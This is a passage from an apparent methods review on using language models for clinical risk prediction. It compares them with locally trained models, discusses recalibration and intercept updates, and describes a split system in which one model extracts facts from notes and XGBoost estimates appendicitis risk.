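The flat curves may be partly due to the small amount of data. About 16% of the sepsis patients died, so a training set of ten contained only one or two deaths. A curve fitted to so few deaths is largely guesswork, and the calibration curves varied widely between training sets, although their average looked reasonable. Beta calibration had the best overall results in this study, so it is worth trying, but a hospital should compare net benefit at its own thresholds before choosing a method.

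### Whether the method keeps its advantage

A common reason for asking a language model is that it needs no training data. If the risks need correcting with local patients, a hospital could use the same patients to train an ordinary model instead, and such models have ranked patients better in the direct comparisons with large test groups:

| Study and task | Language model, AUROC | Locally trained model, AUROC |
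|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, discharge | 0.629 (GPT-4) | 0.847 |
| Brown and colleagues, intensive care | 0.602 (GPT-4) | 0.894 |
| Kuo and colleagues, death | 0.874 (GPT-5.3 Instant) | 0.913 |
| Yang and colleagues, depression screen, third-years | 0.820 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.835 |

The random survival forests that Zambrano Chaves and colleagues trained for comparison also ranked patients better for every cancer in both datasets. Recalibration wouldn't change these results, because the usual corrections either preserve the patients' order or create ties. The gap is much smaller with recent models, although the tasks differ too much to attribute this to the models alone.

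The most important correction, an intercept update, requires only the overall rate of the outcome, not records linking individual patients to their outcomes. If a hospital knows that 8.1% of its laparotomy patients die within 30 days, it can shift the model's risk estimates until they average 8.1%. The rate has to come from similar patients, and a small hospital's own rate may be too uncertain. With 1,000 patients like those in the invented cohort, the 95% interval for the correction to the odds extends by a factor of 1.3 in each direction. With 100 patients and about six deaths, the factor is 2.3, and a national rate may be safer.

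Bigan and Dufour's results support a second reply, that language models make better use of a few patients than ordinary methods do. With ten patients in the prompt, the two models had AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.94, about what ordinary methods reached with 50. The models beat every ordinary method by a statistically clear margin on all three tasks with ten patients, and on two of them with 20. This lead disappeared when the researchers removed every sign that the task was medical by calling each patient a "sample", replacing the names of the tests and outcomes with codes, and rescaling the values. Removing the units alone made no difference. The lead therefore came from medical knowledge rather than a general ability to find patterns in small tables.

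This leaves a fairly narrow range in which the language model is ahead. A hospital may need only ten patients to get useful rankings, but it needs a hundred or more deaths to check whether the risks are calibrated, and by then it has enough data to train a competing model. The argument for the language model is stronger for rare diseases, where hospitals could pool their records to test one fixed prompt even though none of them has enough patients to train its own model.

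The third reply is that a language model can read free text, such as a doctor's notes, which an ordinary formula can't use directly. But this doesn't require the language model to estimate the risk. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, built a system for suspected appendicitis in children that splits the work:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, reads the note and fills in a fixed list of facts, such as temperature, white cell count and the width of the appendix on ultrasound.
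2. A program checks each value against plausible limits. A temperature of 52°C, for example, becomes a missing value.
3. An XGBoost model, trained on 580 children from a hospital in Regensburg, calculates the risk from these facts.

On 202 other children from Regensburg, the system had an AUROC of 0.982. It missed 2 of 86 cases of appendicitis, while GPT-5.5 missed 17 when it made the diagnosis itself. At a second hospital, in Düsseldorf, the AUROC fell to 0.804. The system missed 15 of 230 cases there, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5, but it also wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 43 of the 71 children without it, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.881, compared with 0.866 for diagnosing appendicitis in every child. The comparison in Düsseldorf therefore mostly reflects how readily each system diagnosed appendicitis.

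Two features of the study probably make the system look better than it is. First, a program wrote the notes from tables of patient data and the same Llama model then reworded them, so they lacked the abbreviations and contradictions of real notes. Second, the list of facts includes the length of the hospital stay, which no one knows when a child arrives.

The order of the text affected accuracy more when the models made the diagnosis themselves. When Bateni and Abdolali swapped the two halves of each note, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 75% to 62% in Regensburg and rose from 71% to 80% in Düsseldorf. The split system's accuracy fell by about four points in both. This is a good reason to vary the order of the facts between calls when asking a language model for the risk directly.

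The split system also needed recalibration. Its calibration slope in Düsseldorf was 0.51, so its predicted risks were far too extreme. Logistic recalibration improved the Brier score from 0.150 to 0.140 in Düsseldorf and from 0.118 to 0.046 in Regensburg. But the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same children, which makes it look better than it would on new children.

In the cancer study, a language model extracted facts from clinicians' notes on patients in the Providence hospital network, and both GPT-5.6-Sol and the survival forests worked from those facts. The forests still ranked patients better. This suggests that reading notes and estimating risks are separate skills, and that a hospital can use a language model to read notes without relying on it to estimate risks.

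Another option is to train a language model directly on notes and outcomes. *CURA* (2026) does this with clinical models, adjusting their uncertainty to match both their error rates on individual patients and the risks among similar patients. This training requires full access to the model, which rules out most commercial ones. Jang and colleagues add that this kind of training works better for token probabilities than for probabilities the model states in its answer. Records contain outcomes, not true risks, so training a model to write the outcome as a number would teach it to state only extreme values.

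A hospital with enough data can also combine the two approaches. It can enter the language model's pooled risk $p$ into its own formula beside the usual measurements $x_1, x_2$ and so on:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Without the measurements, this is Platt scaling. If the language model's estimates contain useful information from the notes that isn't in the measurements, $\beta$ will be clearly above zero and the combined risks should be more accurate for new patients. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the hospital can stop paying for calls to the model.
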